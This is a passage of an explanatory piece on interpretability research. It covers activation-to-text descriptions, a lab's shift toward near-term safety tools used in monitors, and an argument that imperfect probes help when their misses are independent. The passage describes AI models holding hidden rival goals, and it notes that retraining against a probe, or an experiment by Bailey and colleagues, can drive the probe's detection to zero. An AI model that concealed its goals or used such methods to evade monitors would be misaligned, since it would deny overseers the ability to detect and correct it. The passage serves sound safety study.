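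The descriptions may still be wrong. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a private code that nobody else could read would score as well as a true account in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their audit findings with other methods.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how networks work, but now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to reach. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The tools are increasingly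 needed because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Nanda argues, as Henry reports it, that an unreliable tool is still worth having if it makes different mistakes from the other checks. Suppose behavioral tests miss half of all rival goals and a probe misses 70%. If their misses are independent, only 35% of rival goals get past both. If the probe misses every goal that the tests miss, half get past both, and the probe adds nothing. Developers can cause this overlap themselves if they retrain a model until the probe stops raising alarms, because the retraining may remove only the signs of the rival goal that the probe could detect, and not the goal itself.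 Henry cites an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues, who had either access to the probe or control over the model's training, drove the probe's detection rate to zero.
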